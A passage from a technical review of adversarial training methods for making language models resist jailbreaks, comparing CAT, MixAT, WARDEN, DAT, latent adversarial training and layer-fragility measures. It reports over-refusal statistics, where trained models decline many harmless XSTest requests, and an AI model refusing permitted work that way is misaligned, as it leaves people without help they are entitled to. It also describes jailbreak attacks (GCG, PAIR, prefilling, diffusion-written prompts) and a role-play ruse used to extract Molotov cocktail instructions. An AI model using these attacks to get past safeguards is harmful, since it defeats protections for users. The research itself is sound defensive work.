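| Zephyr-7B | 67.5% | 15% | 50.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82.5% | 25% | 48.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.5% | 15% | 52.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.5% | 7.5% | 42.0% | 47.2% |

The improvement is far too large to be explained by chance results on a few requests, and it depends on combining the two attacks. On Llama-3-8B, attacks still succeeded on 70% of the harmful requests after training on rewritten requests alone. The rate was 37.5% when training alternated between rewritten requests and embedding attacks, and 25% when the embedding attack started from the rewritten text. Generating all the attacks in advance against the original model, instead of generating new ones during training, raised the rate from 25% to 52.5%.

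MixAT is weaker than CAT against attacks that add gibberish, such as GCG. GCG succeeded on 22.5% of requests to Llama-3-8B after MixAT, compared with 7.5% after CAT. Adding some GCG prompts to MixAT's training mix reduced GCG's success rate to 2.5%, and the share of requests on which any attack succeeded to 15%. It also raised the estimated training cost from about $8 to $64, which loses much of the saving that embedding attacks were meant to provide.

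### WARDEN: giving harder examples more weight

CAT and MixAT average the loss over all the attacked examples, so a few requests on which the model still fails badly may have little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, address this with WARDEN, which keeps the attack and changes only how training combines the losses. It considers every reweighting of the examples that stays within a distance $r$ of equal weights, and trains against the one with the highest loss. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The problem then simplifies to

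$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big\{\lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\,\log \mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{L_\theta}{\lambda+\kappa}\Big)\Big]\Big\}$$

where $L_\theta$ is the loss on one attacked example and $\kappa$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The sum $\lambda+\kappa$ controls how unequal the weights are. Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Ordinary averaging gives the last one 25% of the weight. With $\lambda+\kappa=10$ it gets about 33%, and with $\lambda+\kappa=1$ about 95%. Developers can either let the model learn $\lambda$ along with its weights or calculate the best value afresh for each batch.

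Zhang and colleagues averaged the success rates of four attacks: plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, GCG and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks. For Mistral-7B, adding WARDEN to CAT reduced the average from 10% to about 5.6%. Adding it to CAPO reduced the average from 44.1% to 20.6% with $\lambda$ recalculated for each batch. With $\lambda$ fixed at 5, the average was 53.6%, worse than CAPO alone, so emphasising hard examples helps only if the emphasis is well tuned.

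Some of the gains came with more over-refusal. On Zephyr-7B, WARDEN reduced CAPO's average attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of simple harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. The tests left out PAIR, the attack that most clearly exposed CAT's weakness. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to known hard examples does not guarantee protection against very different attacks.

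### DAT: covering more kinds of prompt

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that adversarial training can fail because the inner attack misses the worst perturbation near a training prompt, or because the training prompts cover too little of the language people use. CAT mainly addresses the first problem. The second could explain why models that withstand elaborate attacks may still comply when a user puts the request in the past tense or translates it.

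Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates the missing prompts with a diffusion language model. Unlike an ordinary language model, which writes from left to right, a diffusion model can fill in gaps anywhere in a text. The researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer and had the diffusion model fill in prompts that could have led to it. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they were defending, for a total of 1,600. They then trained on these prompts using a version of CAT with no perturbation bound, so only the number of attack steps limited the attack.

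Hu and colleagues prove that the average loss on the generated prompts differs from the average on real prompts by at most $2M\eta$. Here $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\eta$ is the average distance between the generated and real distributions of prompts for a given harmful answer. The guarantee weakens as the generator's distribution moves away from the true distribution of harmful prompts, which nobody knows.

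In tests on 100 harmful requests to Llama-3-8B, at least one of five attacks succeeded on 88% after CAT, 77% after the version of MixAT that includes GCG, and 36% after DAT. For Qwen2.5-14B the figures were 93%, 75% and 18%. As the number of generated prompts per behaviour rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of the strongest attack on Llama-3-8B fell from 54% to 22%. The embedding attack was still necessary, because without it best-of-N sampling succeeded on 88% of requests, compared with none after full DAT.

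However, most of these comparisons depended on an attack that used a diffusion model to fill in prompts, the same method that had produced DAT's training data, although the requests were new. This attack succeeded on 88% of requests to Llama-3-8B after CAT and 32% after DAT. The other four attacks showed no clear advantage for DAT. For example, GCG succeeded on 4% of requests after CAT and 8% after DAT, while PAIR succeeded on 13% after CAT and 8% after DAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT did better than CAT against three of those four attacks, but the model answered fewer harmless XSTest requests after DAT (46.4%) than after CAT (54.4%). The experiments show that DAT closes a serious gap in CAT's protection, but a held-out attack method would be a better test of whether it covers natural language more widely.

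## Training against attacks on several hidden layers at once

MixAT and DAT strengthen embedding attacks by starting them from a wider range of prompts, whereas targeted latent adversarial training attacks deeper layers of the network. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb the residual stream at four depths in the same training step and aim each attack at a particular harmful answer.

### The algorithm

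Each training example is a harmful request with two answers, one harmful and one harmless. Sheshadri and colleagues had language models write all three texts. Mistral-7B produced the requests, Zephyr-7B, a model tuned to be helpful, wrote the harmful answers, and Llama-2-7B-chat wrote the refusals. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The program runs a batch of requests through the model and adds a perturbation to the hidden states at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 (both models in the jailbreak experiment have 32 layers).
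2. It computes how the loss for the harmful answer changes with each of the four perturbations.
3. It moves all four a small step in the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely, then shrinks any perturbation that exceeds its own bound. It repeats steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. It holds the perturbations fixed and updates the model's weights so that the harmless answer becomes more likely and the harmful one less likely.
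5. It also trains on ordinary conversations, without perturbations, to protect the model's normal behaviour.

The search is literally projected gradient descent, because it lowers the loss on the harmful answer instead of raising the loss on the harmless one. It perturbs only the prompt tokens, because the inner attack uses the harmful answer while the outer update also uses the harmless one, and a perturbation at the fifth token of the answer would apply to two different words.

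### The loss terms

Let $y$ be the harmless answer, $\hat y$ the harmful answer, and $\delta$ the four perturbations together. The inner attack minimises

$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\log P_\theta(\hat y\mid x,\delta)\;-\;\log\big(1-P_\theta(y\mid x,\delta)\big)$$

The first term falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely, and the second as the refusal becomes less likely. The outer update uses the same expression with the answers swapped:

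$$L_{\text{defence}}=-\log P_\theta(y\mid x,\delta)\;-\;\log\big(1-P_\theta(\hat y\mid x,\delta)\big)$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that each answer is a single token. Without a perturbation, the model refuses with probability 0.95 and complies with probability 0.01, so the defence loss is only 0.06 and the model has little to learn. The attack then finds a perturbation that changes these probabilities to 0.40 and 0.50. This lowers the attack loss from 7.60 to 1.20 and raises the defence loss to 1.61, leaving a substantial error for the weight update to correct.

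The second term of the defence loss needs no cut-off like CAT's because it can never fall below zero. It falls from 0.69 when the harmful answer has probability 0.5 to 0.01 when it has probability 0.01. For a long answer, the probability of the exact text is tiny even when the model is complying, so the term is useful only if applied to each token separately. Sheshadri and colleagues write it that way for their unlearning experiments.

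The last part of the loss protects ordinary behaviour, and they tried two versions of it. For Llama-2 they trained the model to reproduce the answers in UltraChat. For Llama-3 they used a KL penalty, which compares the trained model's probabilities for the next token with those of the original:

$$L_{\text{benign}}=\mathrm{KL}\big[P_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary request and $\theta_0$ is the original model. The penalty is zero if the model being trained gives every token the same probability as the original does, whatever answer the dataset contains. Sheshadri and colleagues found that this version generally preserved performance better. They suggest that a capable model benefits little from imitating a dataset whose answers are worse than its own.

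On Llama-3, untargeted training protected the model about as well as targeted training, or slightly worse, in most tests, but much worse against GCG and prefilling. It did less damage to general performance. An untargeted attack may succeed by making the model produce nonsense instead of refusing, and training against this doesn't necessarily stop the model from complying with harmful requests.

### Why four layers may work better than one

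Sheshadri and colleagues report that perturbing several layers typically worked better than perturbing one. They settled on four roughly evenly spaced layers, a rule of thumb they reached by trial and error. They give no figures for the comparison and don't explain the result, but the structure of the residual stream suggests two possible explanations.

The simpler one is that the attack is stronger. Each perturbation stays in the running sum, so by layer 30 the hidden state has shifted by the sum of all four, plus any resulting change in the outputs of the layers in between. If each perturbation has a maximum length of 1, the direct shift can reach 4 when all four point the same way, and 2 when they are at right angles. An attack on layer 30 alone can shift the state by at most 1. The joint attack can also reproduce any single-layer attack by setting the other three perturbations to zero.

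The other explanation is that a model attacked only at layer 8 could learn to cancel the perturbation in the next few layers. The deeper layers would then receive almost normal hidden states, so training would do little to change how they respond to abnormal ones. Attacking layers 16, 24 and 30 as well prevents this.

If only the first explanation is right, attacking a single layer with a larger bound should work just as well. Testing this would require comparing attacks on one layer with attacks on four at the same total strength.

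### The jailbreak results

In the jailbreak experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues added the hidden-layer attacks to an existing recipe that combined refusal training with embedding attacks like those in CAT. They tested six attacks, including AutoPrompt, an older gradient-guided token search that resembles GCG, and a combination of many-shot prompts and GCG. GPT-4o graded the responses using instructions from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. The table gives the attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three training runs for the trained models.

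| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With embedding and hidden-layer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Refusal training without any attack accounts for much of the improvement, except against PAIR. The full method reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%, while refusal training alone left it unchanged.

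The Llama-3 comparison does not show how much attacking the hidden layers contributed, because it has no model trained with embedding attacks alone. The Llama-2 experiment includes such a model. Training with embedding attacks alone reduced PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0%, prefilling's from 27.7% to 4.3%, and GCG's from 16.8% to 1.9%. Also attacking the hidden layers during training gave the best average robustness, but it could lower these rates by only a few more percentage points. MMLU accuracy fell from 46.4% for the original Llama-2 to 44.8% with embedding attacks and 44.1% with R2D2.

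The saving in computation is much clearer. By Sheshadri and colleagues' count, R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many forward and backward passes as plain refusal training, and their own method needed 9 times as many, so R2D2 needed over 700 times as many as their method. Embedding attacks alone also needed 9 times as many as plain refusal training, so attacking the four hidden layers added no passes. R2D2 used about 36 times as many GPU hours as their method. The two ratios probably differ because GCG can test many candidate prompts in parallel, which a count of passes doesn't reflect.

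### The October 2026 retest

Sheshadri and colleagues released their trained models. In October 2026, Akhondzadeh and colleagues attacked the Llama-3 version again, using 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. GCG succeeded on 11% of the requests and PAIR on 56%. Prompts written by a diffusion model, the same kind of attack Hu and colleagues used to test DAT, succeeded on 92%. For 96% of the requests, at least one attack succeeded.

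Hu and colleagues had tested the same released model earlier in 2026. The table compares the three teams' results before and after latent adversarial training, for the attacks that all three used.

| Test | Plain requests | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 8.6% → 0% | 19.7% → 0.9% | 8.9% → 3.3% |
| Hu and colleagues | 33% → 1% | 39% → 9% | 30% → 15% |
| Akhondzadeh and colleagues | 37% → 4% | 59% → 11% | 70% → 56% |

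Most of the disagreement already appears in the figures for the original model, before any defence was applied, and the choice of judge explains part of it. When Sheshadri and colleagues regraded their own experiment with the HarmBench classifier, PAIR's success rate on the original Llama-3 rose from 8.9% to 54.0% and GCG's from 19.7% to 59.6%. The new GCG figure is almost exactly what the retest found, although the retest used a third judge, a small classifier trained on StrongREJECT scores.

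The number of attempts also matters. The retest sampled 1,000 answers to each plain request, ran GCG for 250 steps, and used 20 candidate PAIR prompts per request.

For PAIR, implementation seems to matter even more. Hu and colleagues and Akhondzadeh and colleagues agree within three points on every other attack against the latent-trained model, but they differ by 41 points on PAIR. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found similar gaps for the other models they retested, which they attribute to their version of PAIR being more effective. The 3.3% in the original experiment therefore depends as much on how PAIR was implemented as on the model's robustness.

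The original tests did not include diffusion-written prompts. The retest used 1,024 of them for each request, so if each prompt had an independent 0.25% chance of success, at least one would succeed on about 92% of the requests. Rare mistakes by the judge would add up in the same way. But the number of attempts does not fully explain the result. Best-of-N sampling also made 1,000 attempts per request and never succeeded against this model, although it had succeeded on every request to the original model. Best-of-N changes the spelling and capitalisation of a request, while the diffusion model writes new prompts.

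The training worked well against plain requests and GCG in all three tests, but the results suggest that it works much less well against prompts in new wording. There was a hint of this in the original experiment, when Sheshadri and colleagues tested their model by hand. They got past its refusals by posing as a student who had heard about Molotov cocktails in a history lesson and wanted to know how people made them.

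Hu and colleagues' results also weaken the case for attacking hidden layers rather than embeddings during training. In their tests of Llama-3-8B, at least one attack succeeded on 94% of requests to the latent-trained model and on 88% of requests to a model trained with CAT. GCG and PAIR also succeeded slightly more often against the latent-trained model. The two models were trained on different data, so the choice of layer may not explain the difference, but the comparison provides no evidence that attacking deeper layers protects better against unfamiliar prompts.

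The retest also found more over-refusal. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their Llama-3 model answered 99.8% of harmless requests, written by GPT-4 in the style of the harmful ones. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that it answered only 52.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 80% for the original model. The two tests used different requests and different ways of recognising a refusal. Sheshadri and colleagues searched for standard refusal phrases, a method that can easily miss indirect refusals. Of the 250 harmless XSTest requests, the model refused 2 flatly and 115 indirectly.

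The model at least varied its replies. Its 100,000 answers to plain harmful requests in the retest included 93,916 different texts, whereas DAT's Llama-3 model gave the same answer more than 99% of the time. The training data probably explain the difference. Llama-2 wrote a separate refusal for each request in Sheshadri and colleagues' dataset, while DAT builds on CAT, which always uses the same refusal sentence.

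### How researchers use the method now

Most recent papers treat latent adversarial training as an established method, using it as a baseline or as part of a larger system. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a defence that adjusts selected features of the hidden states while the model is running, without changing the weights. The comparison uses twelve jailbreaks. Six wrap the request in a fixed template, and the other six rewrite it, for example as an appeal to expert authority.

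On Llama-3.1-8B, the two defences made the model about equally safe, but latent adversarial training reduced its usefulness more, as measured by general knowledge, instruction following and fluency. On two Gemma models and one Qwen model, latent adversarial training reached higher safety than the other defence could. A practical drawback is that its balance between safety and usefulness is fixed once training ends, while developers can adjust the strength of the other defence at any time. The main comparison pools templates and rewritten requests, so it does not show how well latent adversarial training handles rewording alone.

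Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, use the method to protect privacy. In their system, several parties give confidential documents to a language model and ask questions about them, and an attacker tries to make the model repeat the private details. They use latent adversarial training only to prevent word-for-word repetition. A separate monitor checks the output for paraphrased private information and rewrites the output if necessary.

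He et al. turned three language models into text classifiers. For each model, they tried several combinations of layer and perturbation bound and kept the best. The inner attack always ran for eight steps and perturbed the last 20 tokens at one layer.

| Model | Layers in the model | Attacked layer | Perturbation bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 8 | 1.5 |
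| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 4 | 0.5 |

Each attack step was a fifth as long as the bound, so five steps in the same direction would take the perturbation from zero to its limit, and the remaining three could only change its direction. The bounds are not comparable between models, because a change of length 1 is larger relative to short hidden states than to long ones. Sheshadri and colleagues also chose their bounds by trying several, and they list the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation as choices that strongly affected the results. Nobody has yet provided a rule for finding the right bound for a new model.

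### A low-rank defence with attacks from a smaller model

He and colleagues also reduced the cost of both halves of the training. For the outer update, they freeze the whole model and train only a small correction at one layer:

$$\Phi(h)=h+R^{\top}(Wh+b-Rh)$$

The matrix $R$ picks out 64 directions in the hidden state $h$. The correction replaces the state's values along those directions with $Wh+b$ and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Training adjusts only $R$, $W$ and $b$, which for Llama-3.1-8B total about half a million numbers, or 0.0066% of the model's weights. The attack takes place at layer 4 and the correction at layer 8.

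The classifier reads its answer from the last token, but He and colleagues prove that correcting only that token's hidden state generally fails, because attention in the next layer copies information from earlier tokens that the attacker has also altered. If the correction brings the hidden state of each of the last $L$ tokens to within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its unattacked state, and the attack is confined to those tokens, then the next layer's attention output at the last token differs from its unattacked value by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$, where the constant grows with $L$. The theorem assumes that the correction is this accurate, which training does not guarantee. In an experiment with Pythia on film reviews, extending the correction from one token to 20 reduced GCG's success rate from 61% to 26%.

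For the inner attack, He and colleagues compute the perturbation on a smaller copy of the model, then apply it to the full one. To make the copy, they remove a quarter of the neurons in the MLP parts. They score neuron $j$ in layer $l$ by

$$s_{l,j}=\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_t\left|a_{t,j}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{t,j}}\right|$$

where $a_{t,j}$ is the neuron's output at token $t$. A neuron scores highly if it is active and the loss is sensitive to it. The neurons with the highest scores, most of them in the early and middle layers, form the circuit that the attack needs. With a quarter of the neurons gone, each training step needed about 20% less computation, and GCG's success rate after training rose from 26% to 33%. Removing half of them raised it to 89%, and removing a random quarter raised it to 95%. An attack computed on a badly chosen copy apparently does little to the full model, which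 then learns almost nothing from it.

The next table compares the complete method with ordinary latent adversarial training on film reviews. The success rate here is the share of 100 reviews that the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

| Model | GCG success, no defence | After ordinary LAT | After the low-rank method | Computation saved per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
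| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 2% | 15% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99% | 10% | 26% | 41% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 14% | 33% | 31% |

The low-rank method is consistently less robust and saves only a modest amount of computation. It saves more memory, cutting the peak by 57% to 74%, which could make training possible for a team with one small GPU. These tests used a weak attack, with only 10 steps of GCG compared with 250 in the retest of the chat model. He and colleagues expect the computational savings to carry over to chat models, but they have not tested whether the robustness does.

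Another of their tasks shows a limit of latent attacks in general. Such attacks make small changes to the hidden states of existing tokens, and training on them evidently prepares a model poorly for an added string that is long relative to the prompt. The model had to decide whether two passwords matched, and the inputs were only 12 to 20 tokens long, so the 10 tokens that GCG added made up a large part of the text. GCG succeeded on 92% of the examples without a defence, 88% after ordinary latent adversarial training and 52% after the low-rank version. R2D2, which trains on real GCG strings, reduced the rate to 4%.

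All these training runs end after a set amount of training. When Sheshadri and colleagues used their method to remove backdoors, for instance, they made 1,024 updates with 16 examples each. The algorithm from He and colleagues goes through the training data in batches without checking whether attacks still succeed. Training therefore stops at the same point whether the model still fails under most attacks or stopped failing long before.

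## Measuring how weak each layer is and choosing which to train

Developers who attack hidden layers during training have mostly chosen the layers by rule of thumb. Duddu and He, for example, place their four attacks at about 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the network's depth. If developers could measure how weak each layer is, they could use that evidence to choose layers and check whether training had strengthened them. Researchers have proposed several measures, but these often rank different layers as weakest.

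### Three ways to count failures

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, perturb one layer at a time and record which harmful requests then get a harmful answer. Let $A_i^{(l)}$ be 1 if the attack on request $i$ at layer $l$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. For $N$ requests, they calculate three rates:

- The layer-wise attack success rate, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_i^{(l)}$, is the share of requests for which an attack on layer $l$ succeeds.
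- The worst-layer rate, $\max_l \frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_i^{(l)}$, is the same share at whichever layer has the highest one.
- The any-layer rate, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_l A_i^{(l)}$, is the share of requests for which the attack succeeds at one layer or more.

The any-layer rate can be high even when every layer is fairly robust, because the attacker gets another chance at each layer. Suppose a model has 32 layers and an attack on any one of them succeeds on 10% of requests, independently of the others. All 32 attacks then fail on a given request with probability 0.9³², or about 3%, so the any-layer rate is about 97%. If the attacks all succeeded on the same 10% of requests, the any-layer rate would be only 10%. Deeper models are at a disadvantage because they have more layers to attack. With 80 layers and the same independent 10% success rate, the any-layer rate would be above 99.9%.

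The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of 32 safe answers about 28% of the time. Gu and colleagues used the language model QwQ-32B as their judge. It agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 answers, the best result among the three models they tried.

The worst-layer rate has a milder bias. It is usually too high because it is the highest of many noisy estimates. If the true rate is 10% at all 32 layers and each layer is tested on 100 requests, the highest measured rate will typically be 16% or 17%.

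### Random noise in twelve models

Gu and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models with between 28 and 80 layers. They attacked every layer on each of 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, for a total of 43,200 attacks. The basic attack needs no optimisation. It draws a list of random numbers $\delta$, rescales it to match the hidden state $h$, and adds the result to $h$:

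$$\delta'=\mu(h)+\frac{\delta-\mu(\delta)}{\sigma(\delta)}\,\sigma(h)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the numbers in a list and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The attack can add fresh noise before each new token of the answer, and it generally succeeded more often when answers were longer. Without the rescaling, the noise made the Llama models produce nonsense.

The formula gives the noise the same average and standard deviation as the hidden state, so the two have exactly the same magnitude, although Gu and colleagues describe the perturbations as small. If the average is near zero, random noise is almost at right angles to the hidden state, so adding it turns the hidden state by about 45 degrees. By comparison, CAT moves each embedding by at most 10% of the average embedding magnitude.

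On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the worst-layer rate was 41% and the any-layer rate 96%. On Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the rates were 45% and 89%. Most of the requests that failed on the Llama model therefore failed only at layers other than the worst one, although Gu and colleagues conclude that the worst layer accounts for most of the successful attacks.

They also tried a version that takes one step based on the gradient of the loss for a harmful answer. This raised the worst-layer rate to 82% on the Llama model and 74% on the Qwen model. The any-layer rates were already close to their maximum and rose only to 99% and 100%, so they are a poor measure of how much stronger the new attack is. It is unclear why this attack works so well. According to the published formula, it adds the gradient, which for a short step would make the harmful answer less likely. But the step is very long, so the gradient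 may not predict its effect well.

Gu and colleagues use "fragile layers" to mean the layers where attacks succeed most often. They set no threshold, and the differences between layers can be small. In their benchmark of successful attacks, the worst layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its neighbours on either side all have a rate of 35%. The worst-layer rate for this model also varied with the random seed, at 42%, 56% and 65% across three seeds, while the any-layer rate stayed between 92% and 98%. A ranking of layers from a single run may therefore be partly due to chance.

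### Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training

Gu and colleagues used the successful attacks to build a training method. They collected 4,862 cases from eight models in which noise had turned a safe answer into an unsafe one, and kept 40% of the cases for testing. Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training then works as follows:

1. It takes a request from the training cases, together with a layer at which noise had made the model fail.
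2. It adds fresh random noise to the hidden state at that layer.
3. It updates the model so that the original answer becomes more likely despite the noise. Training lasts for only 20 steps.
4. It averages the trained weights $\theta_a$ with the original weights $\theta_b$, using $\lambda\theta_a+(1-\lambda)\theta_b$.

Gu and colleagues chose the largest $\lambda$, up to 0.5, that kept accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, within 5 percentage points of the original model's. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, $\lambda$ was 0.1, so the final weights were 90% original. The table gives the worst-layer rate on the benchmark's test cases and the success rates on the other 420 AdvBench requests and HEx-PHI, two sets of harmful requests not used in training.

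| Model | Share of trained weights (λ) | Worst-layer rate | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.2 | 33% → 20% | 42.9% → 42.1% | 20.2% → 20.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.5 | 60% → 28% | 21.4% → 18.3% | 19.7% → 16.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.3 | 44% → 25% | 24.5% → 16.9% | 43.7% → 9.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.5 | 36% → 13% | 7.4% → 1.9% | 62.8% → 15.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2 | 40% → 20% | 38.8% → 33.3% | 62.0% → 14.7% |
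| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.1 | 35% → 30% | 45.5% → 44.5% | 37.1% → 33.4% |

The worst-layer rate fell for every model, and substantially for most. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which improved by 5 points, much less than the 23-point difference between random seeds. Accuracy on school maths problems fell by 1 to 5 points for five of the models and rose by 9 points for the other. The worst layer also changed in all six models, for example from layer 27 to layer 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B, so a list of fragile layers made before training may soon be out of date.

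Despite its name, the method does not search for the most harmful perturbation. In Kumari and colleagues' image classifiers, random noise did not produce the gain that an optimised attack did. The benchmark is also lenient because its cases come from the same kind of noise as the training cases. The training and test cases all come from the same 100 requests, with about six cases per request for each model, so many test requests also appeared in training unless the cases were split by request. Good results on this benchmark do not show that the models would withstand an optimised attack.

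The other two columns of the table are a better test of whether the training generalises, but the gains in them are uneven. The large improvements on HEx-PHI in three models suggest that noise training can make some models refuse more harmful requests. However, the starting figures are hard to interpret, because Gu and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rarely complied with the first 100 AdvBench requests without added noise, yet the table gives a rate of 45.5% for the other 420.

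### Criticality in image classifiers

Another approach is to attack the input and measure how each layer changes the effect of the attack. Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*, do this for image classifiers. They define the weakness of the features $F_i$ that layer $i$ produces as

$$W(F_i)=\frac{1}{N_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\|F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)\|_2\Big]$$

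where $N_i$ is the number of values in the layer's output. The layer's criticality is the ratio

$$C_i=\frac{W(F_i)}{W(F_{i-1})}$$

If weakness is 0.02 after one layer, 0.06 after the next and 0.03 after the third, the second layer has a criticality of 3 and the third has 0.5, so the second amplifies the attack and the third dampens it. To save time, Gopal and colleagues compute one PGD attack on the classifier's output instead of searching for a separate worst case at each layer. They then run the clean and attacked images through the network, which gives every layer's score at once.

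CLAT first trains the whole classifier on attacked images, usually for 50 passes through the data. It then freezes all but the most critical layers, about 5% of the total, and trains those layers so that the model classifies correctly and their outputs change less under attack. Every ten passes, it recalculates each layer's criticality score and may switch to training other layers.

On CIFAR-10, CLAT raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier under PGD from 56.35% to 59.54%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks that was not used in training, accuracy rose from 46.22% to 49.45%. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 81.38% to 83.78%. Gopal and colleagues attribute the gains to reducing robust overfitting, in which robustness to new images falls as training continues.

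The choice of layers made a large difference. Accuracy under PGD was 51.44% with randomly chosen layers. It was 54.22% when CLAT's first choice of layers was kept throughout, which was still worse than ordinary adversarial training. This is the best evidence that a layer score can improve training, but it comes entirely from image classifiers. The score was also used to choose which layers' weights to update, whereas latent adversarial training requires choosing where to attack.

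One weakness of the score is that it depends on the scale of a layer's output. A layer that doubles every number it receives has a criticality of 2, even if the network is no easier to fool. *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* (Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow, 2022) avoids this by dividing the change at each layer by the length of the clean output, so that doubling every number makes no difference.

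Bakiskan and colleagues also trained image classifiers against attacks, froze the early layers, and retrained the later layers from scratch on clean images. By varying how many layers they froze, they estimated how much each one contributed to robustness, and they concluded that early layers matter most. However, adversarially training the first quarter of their ResNet only made the classifier less confident in its wrong answers and did not improve accuracy under attack.

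### Intrinsic dimension

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, use the intrinsic dimension of each layer's hidden states to choose which layer to attack, so they need no trial attacks. If this dimension is low, an attack usually moves the hidden states off the surface where the hidden states of real inputs lie, just as a push usually moves a point off a sheet of paper. Earlier research suggests that training on states off this surface improves robustness, while ordinary accuracy improves with training on states that stay on it.

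To estimate the dimension $I$, Altinisik and colleagues measure the distance from each hidden state to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The ratio $\mu$ of the larger distance to the smaller should follow the distribution

$$f(\mu\mid I)=I\,\mu^{-(I+1)}$$

This implies that the average of $\ln\mu$ is $1/I$, so if the second neighbour is typically about 10% further away than the nearest, the dimension is about 10. The SMAAT method attacks the layer with the lowest dimension, or the deepest such layer if several are tied.

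In encoders such as BERT, which read a whole text to classify or search it, the last layer had the lowest dimension. The first layer had the lowest dimension in image models and in decoders such as Llama-2-7B, which generate text. For decoders, SMAAT is therefore the same as ordinary adversarial training on embeddings.

Attacking an encoder's last layer takes little compute because the gradient only has to pass through the final classifier. SMAAT needed 25% to 33% of the processor time of standard adversarial training. On a set of restaurant and business reviews, BERT's average accuracy under three word-replacement attacks was 8.0% after normal training, 10.6% after a version of FreeLB that attacks the embeddings, and 75.9% after SMAAT. When Altinisik and colleagues attacked different layers of BERT during training, the model became steadily more robust as the attacked layer got closer to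 the last.

They also trained encoders as safety filters, which check prompts before a chat model receives them. GCG strings fooled the normally trained BERT filter on every harmful AdvBench prompt, but the SMAAT-trained BERT filter detected all of these prompts. On a more varied dataset, SMAAT's advantage over embedding attacks ranged from 3 percentage points for BERT to 63 for RoBERTa, a similar encoder.

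The size of these gains is surprising because SMAAT freezes the earlier layers and retrains only the classifier on top, so an attacked text still produces the same hidden state as it did before training. The main experiments all use encoders, so they do not test whether the first layer is the right choice for a chat model.

### Layers that favour agreement

Harmful answers often begin with a word such as "Sure". Ouyang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, look for the layers that make such words likely. They take the hidden state at each layer and apply the model's final step to it, as if the layer were the last one. This gives a probability $P_l(t\mid x_j)$ for each possible next token $t$ after harmful prompt $x_j$. The layer's toxic score is the total probability of a list of agreeing words, averaged over $N$ prompts:

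$$S(l)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\;\sum_{t\in T_{\text{affirm}}}P_l(t\mid x_j)$$

Layer-AdvPatcher fine-tunes the layer with the highest score to give harmful answers, so that the model produces many varied examples of the behaviour to be removed. Randomly deleting 10% of the words in each prompt adds more variety. The method then restores the original model and trains it to make these answers less likely, changing only that layer and its neighbours. A KL penalty protects the model's answers to ordinary requests.

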